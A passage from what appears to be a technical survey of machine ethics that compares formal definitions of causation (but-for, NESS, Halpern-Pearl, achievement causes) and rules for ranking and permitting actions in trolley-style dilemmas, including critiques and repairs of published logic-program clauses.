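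An outcome can also be certain without a volition but avoidable with it. For example, a patient who would certainly have died without surgery may die because of the operation. The surgeon's decision to operate caused the death, but it was also the patient's only chance of survival. In the opposite case, the volition makes a previously avoidable outcome certain. Berreby and colleagues use this second case to reproduce a definition of active causal responsibility from stit logic.

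However, the rules don't fit all of the paper's examples. To check simple counterfactual validity, the program repeats every other choice that remains possible. The man's suicide is a choice, so the program would repeat it even if he received asylum, unless the programmer made the refusal a precondition of the suicide. The test of extrinsic necessity allows every combination of choices, including one in which everybody leaves the money on the floor, so the owner's loss does not count as necessary.

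That strictness is sometimes welcome. The program would also reject a gangster's excuse that another gang member would have committed the murder if he hadn't, and Berreby and colleagues agree that we should still condemn him. But people who say "somebody else would have done it" usually mean that somebody else had a reason to do it and probably would have. The tests can't represent this because they treat choices as either fixed or completely free.

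Cruciality has a different problem. Suppose any of several relatives could have stopped the man's drug use. If one of them does, that action is not crucial, because another relative could have stopped it instead. But if none does, each omission is crucial, because the drug use stops in every scenario where that relative acts. Berreby and colleagues suggest that people who share such a failure may share the blame, but the test gives each relative's omission the same result as the omission of a doctor who was the only person able to help.

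### Two factories and the but-for test

Simple counterfactual validity is the *but-for test* applied to pairs of events that the program has already linked. Lawyers often use the test to decide whether there is a link at all. Under the test, an act causes an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, much of the small literature in computational ethics that models causation relies on this definition. The definition fails when more causes are present than the outcome needs.

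Their main example is a village with two factories upstream. The village draws its drinking water from a river that flows out of a lake, and its waterworks can treat the water only if pollution is below a threshold. One factory makes loudspeakers and discharges its wastewater into the lake. The other makes life-saving medicines, and a treatment plant normally cleans its wastewater, but that plant has been out of order since the beginning of the month. Either factory's discharge is enough to bring the lake to the threshold.

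The village loses its water in both versions. In the successive version, the loudspeaker factory starts production a few hours before the medicine factory, while in the simultaneous version they start at the same time.

If we remove either factory's decision to start, the other factory still pollutes the lake, so by the but-for test neither factory caused the loss in either version. Sarmiento and colleagues want the program to name both factories as causes in the simultaneous version, but only the loudspeaker factory in the successive version, because its discharge *preempted* the medicine factory's.

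Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, modify the test for quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. They replace the cause with an action that has no effect, then do the same with every action it preempted. In the successive version, we would first replace the loudspeaker factory's start. The medicine factory would then cause the loss, so we would replace its start too, and the village would keep its water. Khan and colleagues prove that the outcome disappears if the other actions are still possible and no condition under which the quantity changes was true initially.

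This can confirm a cause we have already identified, but it would be a poor way to find one. If we wrongly began with the medicine factory, we would also end up neutralising both factories, and the loss would still disappear.

### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set") in response to these failures, building on an idea from Hart and Honoré. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without that condition. A condition can therefore be a cause even if the outcome was unavoidable.

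Wright distinguishes three questions about a legal claim: whether the defendant behaved in a way that could make him liable, whether that behaviour contributed to the injury, and whether other causes reduce or cancel his liability. Wright considers only the second question purely factual, and Sarmiento and colleagues intend their causal model for that question alone.

To find the causes of a formula that is true at some time, their definition proceeds as follows:

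1. **Sufficient minimal backing.** Choose a smallest set of literals that makes the formula true. For example, `p ∨ (q ∧ r)` has two possible backings, {`p`} and {`q`, `r`}.
2. **Weak necessity.** For each part of the backing, find a smallest set of events at one moment that made it true. It must not have been true already.
3. **Persistence.** Check that this part stayed true from then until the time in question.

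The events that pass are the *direct NESS-causes*. For a single literal, the direct NESS-cause is the last event that made it true. If two simultaneous events each made it true, each is a smallest set by itself, so both are causes. For a literal that has been true since the start, the program adds an artificial event at time −1, which stands for whatever happened before the story began.

Direct causes are often triggered events, which matter little when we assess someone's conduct. The definition therefore recursively replaces each triggered event with the causes of its triggering conditions, until only actions and initial facts remain. It does not trace the causes of an action, because the agent's choice ends the chain, as in the 2018 program of Berreby and colleagues.

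In the hitman case, the shot is the last event that made the man's death true. The trolley never kills him because it can kill only a living person. Even if Hank changes the switch, no causal chain leads from his action to the death.

### The causes of the water loss

Sarmiento and colleagues describe the pollution case with two actions and two triggered events. With shorter names for the fluents, these are:

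| Event | Condition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker factory starts | None | `waste_l`, jobs |
| Medicine factory starts | None | `waste_m`, medicine |
| Discharge (triggered) | `waste_l ∨ (waste_m ∧ broken)` | `polluted` |
| Waterworks fails (triggered) | `polluted` | `no_water` |

The simultaneous version then unfolds like this, leaving out the jobs and the medicine:

| Time | True fluents | Events |
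|---|---|---|
| 0 | `broken` | Both factories start |
| 1 | `broken`, `waste_l`, `waste_m` | Discharge |
| 2 | `broken`, `waste_l`, `waste_m`, `polluted` | Waterworks fails |
| 3 | `broken`, `waste_l`, `waste_m`, `polluted`, `no_water` | |

To find the causes of `no_water` at time 3, we work backwards:

1. The failure of the waterworks at time 2 made `no_water` true.
2. The failure occurred because the lake was polluted, and the discharge at time 1 made `polluted` true.
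3. The condition for the discharge had two backings at time 1. The first is {`waste_l`}, which came from the loudspeaker factory's start. The second is {`waste_m`, `broken`}, which came from the medicine factory's start and from whatever had put the treatment plant out of order.

Both factories are therefore causes of the water loss, and so is the earlier breakdown. Sarmiento and colleagues present all three as a single sufficient set. But they require a backing to be minimal, so there should be two sets, one containing only the loudspeaker factory and the other containing the medicine factory and the breakdown. Splitting the set this way doesn't change the list of causes.

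In the successive version, suppose the medicine factory starts at time 1, so its wastewater exists from time 2. The conditions for a discharge still hold then, so a second discharge occurs, and the medicine factory is one of its causes. But the lake is already polluted, so the second discharge does not make `polluted` true. No causal chain leads from the medicine factory to the failure of the waterworks, so of the two factories, only the loudspeaker factory caused the loss.

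This result depends on treating the pollution and the water loss as fluents that become true once and then persist. If we instead defined "the village has no water" as shorthand for `waste_l ∨ (waste_m ∧ broken)` and asked about time 3, both backings would be available, and the program would output both factories. The test is therefore factual only relative to how someone has described the domain.

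### Three switches in parallel

Another example shows how the NESS test differs from the alternatives. Inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, Sarmiento and colleagues imagine a circuit with a power source, three switches in parallel and a person strapped to electrodes. The person gets a shock if the source is on and at least one switch is closed.

At the start, only switch 1 is closed and the source is off. At time 0, one agent opens switch 1 while another closes switch 2. At time 1, a third agent closes switch 3 while a fourth turns on the source. At time 2, the conditions for a shock hold.

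The next table compares four ways of finding causes. For the pollution case, it lists only the two factories and leaves out initial facts such as the broken treatment plant. Some entries apply a definition to a case that its authors don't discuss.

| Method | Factories, successive | Factories, simultaneous | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither | Neither | Source |
| Halpern and Pearl's modified definition | Loudspeakers | The two jointly, but neither alone | Source; switches 2 and 3 jointly |
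| Achievement causes | Loudspeakers | Whichever we place first | Source; sometimes switch 2 |
| NESS test | Loudspeakers | Each of them | Source, switch 2 and switch 3 |

By the NESS test, the shock has two backings at time 2, one made up of switch 2 and the source and the other of switch 3 and the source. Sarmiento and colleagues considered leaving out switch 3 because switch 2 was closed first. They decided that this order might be a reason to hold the third agent less responsible, but that it did not rule out closing switch 3 as a cause. The medicine factory in the successive version is different because the lake was already polluted when the factory's wastewater arrived, whereas both switches were closed when the conditions for a shock first held.

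### Interventions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl describe a case by means of variables and equations, and ask what would happen if an *intervention* set some of the variables to other values. Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, summarise the most recent version of their definition. A set of facts causes an outcome if three conditions hold:

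1. The facts and the outcome are actual.
2. If we change the facts and hold some other variables at their actual values, the outcome disappears.
3. No smaller part of the set would do.

In the circuit, turning off the source is enough to prevent the shock. Opening only one of switches 2 and 3 is not enough, because the other is still closed. Opening both prevents the shock, so the closing of the two switches is a joint cause. Batusov and Soutchanski illustrate the same pattern with a forest fire that either a dropped match or a lightning strike could have started. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause by itself.

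A program that has to assess one person at a time needs a further rule for what counts as contributing to a joint cause, unless it uses the NESS test, which here identifies each agent separately.

Interventions are most useful in the successive version of the pollution case. The equations can include one variable for whether the loudspeaker factory's wastewater brought the lake to the threshold and another for whether the medicine factory's did. The first is true and the second is false, because the lake had already reached the threshold. If the loudspeaker factory never starts and we hold the second variable at its actual value, false, the village keeps its water, so the loudspeaker factory was a cause.

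But in this situation the medicine factory pours untreated wastewater into a clean lake and the lake stays clean, which is physically impossible. Sarmiento and colleagues object that a factual inquiry shouldn't depend on situations that violate the laws of the case, and that choosing which variables to hold fixed is a policy decision. They quote a 2018 talk in which Halpern discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's doesn't hit it. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, Halpern has to suppose that she didn't throw and that Billy still missed. He admits that this somewhat violates the way the world works, but says that he and his colleagues tried many other definitions.

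### Achievement causes

Batusov and Soutchanski also wanted to avoid choosing such interventions. They work in the situation calculus, where a scenario is a sequence of actions. An action is an *achievement cause* if it turned the outcome from false to true and no later action in the sequence turned it back. They then identify what had to be true just before that action for it to be possible and have its effect, look for the achievement cause of that condition, and repeat this back to the start of the sequence.

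In the successive version of the pollution case, this approach identifies the loudspeaker factory as the cause without considering any hypothetical situation. In the simultaneous version, the programmer has to choose which factory acts first. Batusov and Soutchanski suggest considering every order that fits the story. Each factory is then a cause in one of the orders, but the two factories don't act simultaneously in either order.

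Sarmiento and colleagues criticise this approach, reporting that in the circuit it would name turning on the source and initially closing switch 1 as causes, although switch 1 was open by the time the conditions for a shock held. Closing switch 2 would be a *maintenance cause*. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) describes maintenance causes as those that mitigate threats to an effect already achieved.

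However, this result depends on the order of the actions, which isn't given in the example. Turning on the source produces a shock only if some switch is already closed. If the agents close switch 2 and then open switch 1, at least one switch is closed throughout, so that condition has held since the initial state. If they open switch 1 first, all the switches are briefly open, and closing switch 2 is an achievement cause. Even in the first order, Batusov and Soutchanski would attribute the condition to an unknowable cause hidden in the initial state, which is a weaker claim than naming switch 1. The stronger objection is that neither order describes two people acting at once. Switch 3 is not a cause in any order, because switch 2 is always closed by then.

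Two later papers extend this approach. In an example where an agent picks up one object, drops it and picks up another, the achievement causes are the first two actions. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) proposes a counterfactual definition that also includes the third. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) covers actions with uncertain outcomes, such as pulling a lever that may stick, and examines whether an action was a cause in each possible execution.

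### Halpern's reply

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern objects that the NESS test looks formal but never defines what it means for a set of events to be *sufficient*. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If Billy's throw is sufficient because it would otherwise have broken the bottle, the NESS test counts it as a cause, even though the bottle was already broken. In a similar poisoning case, Halpern agrees that it matters whether the victim was still alive when the poison took effect, but doesn't see how this helps the NESS test under the most obvious definitions of "sufficient".

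The objection is fair to Wright's informal wording, but Sarmiento and colleagues can answer it because the rules for triggered events in their language determine what is sufficient. A rock breaks the bottle only if the bottle is intact when the rock arrives, so Billy's throw doesn't break it. *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting* (Bochman, 2018) bases a definition on the NESS condition in another formal system, the causal calculus.

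Halpern also gave a definition of sufficiency in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), combining the NESS test with ideas from his work with Pearl. This definition agrees with his and Pearl's on all the examples in their original paper, and it always makes a cause a single fact rather than a joint one. The two approaches are therefore closer than the criticism of interventions implies.

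A Halpern-style theorist can also defend using impossible situations. We suppose that the lake stays clean in order to block one route to the outcome and see whether the other depends on the loudspeaker factory, not to predict what would happen. Khan and colleagues also point to strong experimental evidence that people understand causes by counterfactual reasoning, which matters if a program is supposed to explain its verdicts to them. It is still difficult to decide which interventions to allow, and Halpern himself has written that the right definition is not yet settled.

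The NESS formalisation also involves such decisions. It ends every chain at an action because an agent's choice intervenes, which Gardner disputes in cases of complicity. That rule may be sensible, but it doesn't seem purely factual.

### A person who stands still

Hank's omission is a more serious problem for the NESS formalisation. Suppose he leaves the switch alone, and the trolley starts some way from the approach, as in the earlier examples. The two people are dead at time 3, and we can trace their deaths as follows:

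1. The trolley killed them at time 2, because it was on the main track and so were they.
2. They had been there since the start. The trolley had rolled onto the main track at time 1, because it was on the approach and the switch was not at side.
3. The trolley had rolled onto the approach at time 0 from its initial position. The switch had not been at side since the start.

If Hank does nothing, every causal chain ends in an initial fact, so he does not appear among the causes. If he changes the switch, he is a cause of the man's death. A rule against causing death would therefore forbid him to change the switch but permit him to do nothing. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, but here the encoding produces the difference without any argument for it.

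The formalisation handles some absences. Wright held that a missing condition can be part of a sufficient set, and the program includes negative literals such as `¬side` to represent such conditions. If Hank had moved the switch from side back to main, he would have made `¬side` true and would be a cause of the two deaths. But this works only if some event brought the absence about. In the pollution case, the program identifies whatever broke the treatment plant before the story began as a cause, but not an operator who could have repaired it and didn't.

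Adding the omission events of Berreby and colleagues would not make Hank's omission a direct cause of `¬side`. The omission would have the effect `¬side`, but an event is a direct cause of a literal only if the literal was false beforehand, and `¬side` was already true. The same requirement correctly rules out the medicine factory's later discharge. We could exempt omissions from it, but we would then have to decide again which of the many people who did nothing should count.

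*AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing adverse outcomes when several autonomous programs act together, uses duties to decide which omissions can be causes. It builds on the NESS test by adding variables for absences, each tied to a duty. A signalman's failure to move the switch could then be a cause, but Hank's could be one only if the programmer gave him a duty to move it.

Halpern and Pearl's equations don't need this addition. A variable for Hank's action has one value if he acts and another if he doesn't, and changing it saves the two people, so his inaction is a cause. Representing the presence and absence of an event in the same way is an advantage here, though Batusov and Soutchanski regard it as a defect of such models. Their own definition has the same gap as the NESS formalisation, because only actions in the sequence can be causes. Halpern and Pearl's equations, however, count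 too many causes, since they would also include the inaction of anyone else who could have moved the switch and for whom the programmer had included a variable.

Sarmiento and colleagues recognise the gap and plan to add a relation of preventing. They say that if an agent could have prevented a harm, the fact that he didn't is relevant to an ethical evaluation. They also want to distinguish causing a burglary from enabling it by forgetting to close a door.

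Until then, a program could treat responsibility for letting something happen as a separate question. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) distinguishes active responsibility, for making an outcome happen, from passive responsibility, for letting it happen. Active responsibility corresponds to the deliberative stit of the previous section, so an agent can be actively responsible without acting. If Hank stands still, he is actively responsible for the two deaths when nobody else could have helped, but only passively responsible when Otto could have.

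The paper calls passive responsibility inexcusable if the agent had an option that dominated his actual choice as a way of avoiding the outcome. Hank had one, because changing the switch would have saved the two people whatever Otto did, while standing still made their survival depend on Otto. The comparison covers only the deaths of the two people, so it leaves out the man on the side track, who would have died if Hank had changed the switch.

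## Counting casualties and ranking options

To choose between causing one death and letting two happen, a program needs a way to compare outcomes. It can compare the lists of the dead directly or first turn every harm into a number. In Hank's case, both methods should rank changing the switch higher. They give different answers once a case includes injuries, ties or more than two options.

### A multiset for the dead

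Dietz Saldanha and colleagues record casualties in a separate multiset, so one death is d and two deaths are d ∘ d. If repetitions didn't count, Hank's options would look equally bad.

Keeping the casualties separate makes it easy to compare options. If Hank changes the switch, the trolley ends up on a different track and different people survive, so neither complete final state contains the other. The casualties alone are d and d ∘ d, and the second contains the first. Deckert and colleagues call the fluents in the casualty multiset ethically relevant and those in the other multiset ethically irrelevant. The living are among the irrelevant fluents, so a rescue matters only because it keeps a d out of the casualty multiset.

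The symbol d also doesn't show who died. Both h1 and h2 become d, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the man on the side track from either person on the main track.

### The prefer clause

One clause ranks the options:

```
prefer(A1, A2) ← causes(A1, Z1, D1)
               ∧ causes(A2, Z2, D1 ∘ d ∘ D2)
               ∧ ¬ab_prefer(A1)
```

It ranks A1 above A2 if the casualties of A2 include all those of A1 and at least one more death. D2 stands for any further casualties and may be empty. Z1 and Z2 stand for the ordinary fluents, which can be anything. The last line lets the programmer withhold a preference on other moral grounds, but the program for the bystander case is written on the assumption there are none.

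With Hank's two final states, D1 is d for `change`. The casualties of `donothing` are d ∘ d, which is D1 ∘ d with an empty D2, so the program derives `prefer(change, donothing)`, as intended.

But nothing in the clause restricts it to final states, so the program also compares the opening states, in which nobody is dead, and derives four preferences:

| Conclusion | Casualties of the first option | Casualties of the second option |
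|---|---|---|
| `prefer(change, donothing)` | d, at the end | d ∘ d, at the end |
| `prefer(donothing, change)` | None, at the start | d, at the end |
| `prefer(change, change)` | None, at the start | d, at the end |
| `prefer(donothing, donothing)` | None, at the start | d ∘ d, at the end |

Each option ranks above the other and above itself. Even the conclusion that `change` ranks above `donothing` is unreliable, because it also follows from comparing the start of `change` with the first death under `donothing`. It would still follow if ten people were standing on the side track.

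Dietz Saldanha and colleagues introduce the clause as a way to compare the "two final cases", so the error is in the code rather than the idea. Deckert and colleagues repeat the clause unchanged.

### Comparing only final states

The repair is to compare only states in which no further event can occur:

```
action(Old, OldDead, Event, New, NewDead) ← ⊥
continues(Old ∘ Rest, OldDead ∘ OtherDead) ←
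      action(Old, OldDead, Event, New, NewDead) ∧ ¬ab(Event)
final(Option, State, Dead) ←
      causes(Option, State, Dead) ∧ ¬continues(State, Dead)
```

We then replace both occurrences of `causes` in the `prefer` clause with `final`. Only the two final states remain, and the program derives `prefer(change, donothing)` but none of the other three preferences.

The first line makes every event false by default. Without it, any event the programmer hadn't listed would be unknown, and the program could never establish that no event applies, so it would have no final states to compare. The facts about the trolley's four possible events override this default.

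To test for double effect, the program includes a fact about an imagined case in which Hank changes the switch and the side track is empty. This fact also has the label `change`, so `change` has a second final state, with no casualties. If three people were on the side track, the program would still prefer changing the switch, because it would compare the imagined outcome with the two deaths on the main track. The imagined case needs its own label, such as `change_if_empty`.

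The same thing happens if an option has several possible outcomes, for example because the trolley may derail. The repaired clause ranks A1 above A2 whenever one possible outcome of A1 has fewer deaths than one possible outcome of A2. A programmer would have to decide which outcomes to compare, perhaps the worst of each.

### One death against three injuries

Suppose Hank could also apply a remote brake, which would save everyone on the tracks but injure three passengers. If i stands for an injury, braking leads to i ∘ i ∘ i and changing the switch leads to d. Neither multiset contains the other, so the clause doesn't rank these options.

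It doesn't rank one injury above two injuries either, because it checks only for an extra d. A similar clause for i would fix this. It also can't compare one injury with two deaths, since d ∘ d doesn't contain i. We could add a rule that an outcome gets worse if a death replaces an injury, but we still couldn't determine whether three injuries are worse than one death.

Numbers always give an answer. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, calculate the weight of each effect of an event on a right or value as follows:

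weight = number of people × weight of their group × weight of the right or value

Numerical approaches add up the good effects and subtract the bad ones. If a death counts as −10 and an injury as −4, three injuries total −12 and are worse than a death. If an injury counts as −3, they total −9 and the death is worse. The program's answer therefore depends on a ratio that somebody had to choose, whereas comparing multisets of effects leaves open which outcome is worse.

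Ties also give different results. With one person on each track, the `prefer` clause derives no preference, just as when it can't compare two outcomes. Under the program's rule for permissibility, Hank may change the switch only if that is the preferred option, so the program wouldn't derive that he may. Act utilitarianism, as Berreby and colleagues program it, forbids an option only if another has a higher total, so it would permit both.

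### Four rules applied to one table

Several rules can use utilities. We count each death as −10, each injury as −4, and the survival of each person on the main track as +10. We also give Hank a fourth option, changing the switch so abruptly that one passenger falls and is hurt.

| Option | Deaths | Injuries | Survivors on the main track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
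| Change the switch | 1 | 0 | 2 | +10 |
| Change it abruptly | 1 | 1 | 2 | +6 |
| Brake | 0 | 3 | 2 | +8 |

Berreby and colleagues program the first three rules below. The fourth comes from Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel. Their paper, *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describes a software library that lets robots assess the same action by several ethical principles.

1. Benefits against costs forbids an option if its total is negative.
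2. Act utilitarianism forbids an option if another option has a higher total.
3. The principle of least bad consequence forbids an option if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of another option.
4. The Pareto principle forbids an option if another option *dominates* it. The dominating option must have all its good consequences and no bad consequence that it lacks, and must be better in at least one respect.

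If we treat the harm to each person as a separate consequence, the results are:

| Option | Benefits against costs | Act utilitarianism | Least bad consequence | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Change the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Change it abruptly | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Brake | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

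An agent applies the benefits-against-costs rule to each option separately, so the rule permits the abrupt change even though Hank could easily avoid injuring the passenger. A sensible agent would also need a rule that compares options.

The principle of least bad consequence favours the brake, because no injury is as bad as a death. But this depends on how we divide the consequences. If the three injuries are a single event with a weight of −12, the rule forbids braking and permits both ways of changing the switch. The program of Berreby and colleagues groups victims this way, using one `kill` event for any number of people. They consider the rule most relevant under uncertainty, when an agent might assume that each action will have its worst consequence.

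The Pareto principle permits Hank to do nothing, however many people are on the main track, because each alternative harms somebody who would otherwise be unharmed. The `prefer` clause gives a different result because it does not distinguish between victims. It treats {d} as part of {d, d}, even though the death of the man on the side track is not one of the other two deaths.

The Pareto principle is more demanding when somebody will die in any case. Lindner and colleagues describe an overloaded boat that will sink with all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. He dies either way, so throwing him overboard dominates doing nothing, and the principle forbids inaction. Likewise, if a hitman were certain to shoot the man on the side track, the principle would require Hank to change the switch. Lindner and colleagues also cite a psychological study in which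 people found moral cases difficult exactly where act utilitarianism and the Pareto principle disagree.

### What counts as a benefit

The totals above count each person on the main track whether they die (−10) or survive (+10), but count the man on the side track only if he dies. This doesn't change the order of the four options, but it could change the order in other cases. If three people were on the side track, changing the switch would total −30 + 20 = −10 and doing nothing would total −20, so act utilitarianism would require Hank to kill three people to save two.

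Lindner and colleagues avoid this by giving each person's survival a positive utility equal in size to the negative utility of their death. In the original case, changing the switch has a utility of 2 − 1 = 1 and doing nothing has a utility of 1 − 2 = −1. With three people on the side track, the signs reverse, so Hank should do nothing.

However, the benefits-against-costs rule also depends on which outcomes we score as zero. If we count only deaths, both of Hank's options have negative totals and the rule forbids both. If we also count two people standing safely on a platform as +1 each, doing nothing totals +1 and becomes permissible. We can exclude those two people by counting only the consequences that an option causes, as Lindner and colleagues do in their version of double effect. The ranking then depends on the program's causal model.

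It also depends on what the programmer considers good. In an example from Berreby and colleagues, a doctor chooses between three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. Their program assesses the treatments first by whether they display helpfulness and then by whether they respect the right to life. Its rules give these totals:

| Treatment | Cured | Dead | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
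|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Unchanged patients add nothing to a treatment's value under helpfulness, but they add as much as cured patients under the right to life, because the treatment hasn't violated their right. Act utilitarianism therefore selects Gamma under helpfulness and Alpha under the right to life. The principle of benefits against costs forbids Alpha under helpfulness and permits all three treatments under the right to life. The principle of the least bad consequence selects Alpha under both, because Alpha kills the fewest patients.

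The program also includes *rule utilitarianism*, which assesses the general rule that an action falls under. All three treatments fall under the rule of giving uncertain cures, which has a total helpfulness of −5 + 5 + 20 = 20. The program permits Alpha because the other two treatments compensate for it. Sarmiento and colleagues instead define the principle by asking whether following another rule would produce more utility.

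The printed code for rule utilitarianism records the weight of each action under a rule but not which action the weight belongs to. If two treatments each had a weight of −5, the program would store one fact and count −5 only once. Multisets would have prevented this fault.

### Proportionality

Double effect requires a good enough reason for accepting a harm, and one way to express this is to require a positive total. In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier find such an approach too crude. They object that the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues does not explain proportionality in detail and bases it only on the number of lives saved.

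In their own account, they rank two decisions by their consequences by comparing the good facts with each other and the bad facts with each other, without combining good and bad into one total. One decision is better only if it wins both comparisons. If it wins only one, the result is "undetermined", which the rules in the previous tables never output.

For double effect, they introduce a relation between individual facts. A harm is *proportional* to a benefit if the harm's importance is lower than the benefit's or close to it. They then offer two ways to extend this to sets of facts:

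1. The *democratic* criterion requires every harm to be proportional to at least one benefit.
2. The *elitist* criterion requires every benefit to have at least one harm that is proportional to it.

In their example, Sam wants a candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He considers the guilt proportional to having the candy, but he doesn't consider the punishment proportional. Stealing meets the elitist criterion because of the guilt, but the punishment makes it fail the democratic one. If he buys the candy and gets a free lollipop, losing his money is proportional to both benefits, so buying meets both criteria. Killing the seller meets neither, since Sam would go to jail and never have candy again.

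Both criteria have odd results. Suppose Sam would also feel guilty about killing the seller. Guilt is proportional to the candy, so killing the seller now meets the elitist criterion, even though the only change is an added harm. The democratic criterion doesn't add harms together. If one death is proportional to saving two people, a hundred separate deaths are too, because each passes individually. The seller's death doesn't appear among the harms, because the model defines good and bad facts from the agent's viewpoint.

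Bonnemains and colleagues also assume that proportionality is transitive, which doesn't fit well with "close to". If a harm can be slightly more important than a benefit and still be proportional to it, a chain of small steps can make a very serious harm proportional to a trivial benefit.

In the trolley case, they treat the death of all the people on the main track as a single fact, which avoids the problem with treating the deaths separately. They simply assume that one death is proportional to saving five people, and that five deaths are not proportional to saving one. These assumptions still reflect the number of deaths. The proportionality relation can include other considerations, but the programmer has to supply them. They acknowledge that they don't explain how to assess the orderings.

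### Limits on sacrifice

An agent can exclude options whose cost is too high instead of looking for the best one. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) gives each action a *cost of sacrifice* and each agent a limit on the cost it will accept. The cost could be the number of people an action is guaranteed to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum. If a car has four options that would kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2.

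For Hank's four options, the harms alone total 20 for doing nothing, 10 for changing the switch, 14 for changing it abruptly and 12 for braking. These totals exceed the lowest by 10, 0, 4 and 2. A limit of 0 on this excess works like act utilitarianism applied to harms, so he can only change the switch. A limit of 2 also allows him to brake, and a limit of 4 also allows the abrupt change.

In this logic, an agent faces a dilemma between several statements if every choice within these limits guarantees that one of them will be true, and no smaller set of the statements meets this condition. In the original bystander case, doing nothing has a cost of 1 and changing the switch has a cost of 0. If Hank's limit is 1, both choices are allowed, and he faces a dilemma between the deaths of the two people and the death of the man. If his limit is 0, he can only change the switch, which leads to the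 man's death, so he has no dilemma.

The logic represents an absolute prohibition as an infinite cost, which exceeds any finite limit. But Naumov and Yew require at least one action to have zero cost, so that an agent always has something it may do. The logic therefore can't represent someone who believes that both of Hank's options are absolutely wrong.

Limits become harder to interpret when several agents act together. In Naumov and Yew's main example, two self-driving cars are approaching four pedestrians on a highway. Each car can pull left, go straight or pull right into a bus. One car gives priority to its own passengers, a policy that a Mercedes-Benz manager described in 2016 and the company later retracted. For this car, the cost of an action is the number of its own passengers that the action is guaranteed to kill beyond the minimum, and the limit is 0. The car can't turn into the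 bus, because this would certainly kill its passengers. It may pull left, even though it will crash head-on if the other car goes straight, because that crash isn't guaranteed.

If both cars follow this policy, they can therefore collide without either one exceeding its limit. Applying the limit to their joint decision would rule this out, but the cars would then have to both pull left or both go straight, and the pedestrians would die. Naumov and Yew apply the limits to individual actions. They argue that a policy for a whole fleet might sacrifice a passenger in one Mercedes to save two in another, which seems to contradict the promise to put a car's own passengers first.

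## Encoding rules of permissibility

If only the number of deaths mattered, Hank, Ian and Ned should all act. A program that treats them differently must account for how the one death comes about. Most programmers do this by turning the conditions of double effect into tests of whether the act is wrong in itself, whether the harm is a means to the good outcome, whether the harm is intended, and whether the good is proportionate to the harm.

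### The act itself

An act can have bad consequences without being bad in itself, so a program has to separate the two. In their 2015 program, Berreby and colleagues do this with rights, which they represent as fluents such as `alive`. An event is undesirable if its own effects end such a fluent, desirable if they start one, and indifferent if they do neither. Changing the switch only redirects the trolley and a push only moves a man, so both are indifferent. The condition then takes one line:

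```
impermissible(A) ← not desirable(A), not indifferent(A).
```

This rule has a gap, because an event can be both desirable and undesirable. A single action that took a kidney from an unwilling donor and gave it to a patient would damage the donor's health and restore the patient's. The action would count as desirable, so the rule wouldn't forbid it. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a French version of Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's modular framework, forbids any act that is bad for anyone in any respect. That closes the gap, but it would also forbid the operation if the donor had volunteered, unless the programmer made consent part of the right.

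In the HERA library, Lindner and colleagues give each action a utility of its own, and an action is permissible only if that utility isn't negative. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, a modal logic with operators for what agents believe, intend and ought to do. There, an action is permissible only if the program can't prove an obligation to refrain from it. In both systems, the programmer has to decide beforehand which acts are bad in themselves.

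### Harm as a means

The simplest way to detect a means is to label it. In the prospective logic programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya, a killing has the label `i_kill` if it is intentional and `ni_kill` if it isn't:

```
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← redirect_train, kill(N).
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) ← human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

Hank's case uses the line with `ni_kill` and Ian's the line with `i_kill`. A constraint then excludes every option that involves an `i_kill`. The paper also covers three further cases, in each of which the agent stands at a lever:

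| Agent | What stops the trolley | Reported judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar | A heavy object on the side track, with a man standing in front of it | Permissible |
| Victor | A heavy man, whom the lever drops from a footbridge | Impermissible |
| Walter | A footbridge, which the lever collapses while a man is standing on it | Permissible |

The programs' choices agree with these judgments. But Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has done the moral reasoning in advance. The facts that a human was involved, the train stopped and someone died don't show that the killing was intentional, so the programmer has to label it as intentional and add new labels for every new case.

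Their own program derives the means from the chain of events. In shortened form and with descriptive names for its variables, its main rule for the trolley cases is:

```
impermissible(Act) ← consequence(Act, Harm), undesirable(Harm),
                     prevents(Harm, OtherHarm), undesirable(OtherHarm).
```

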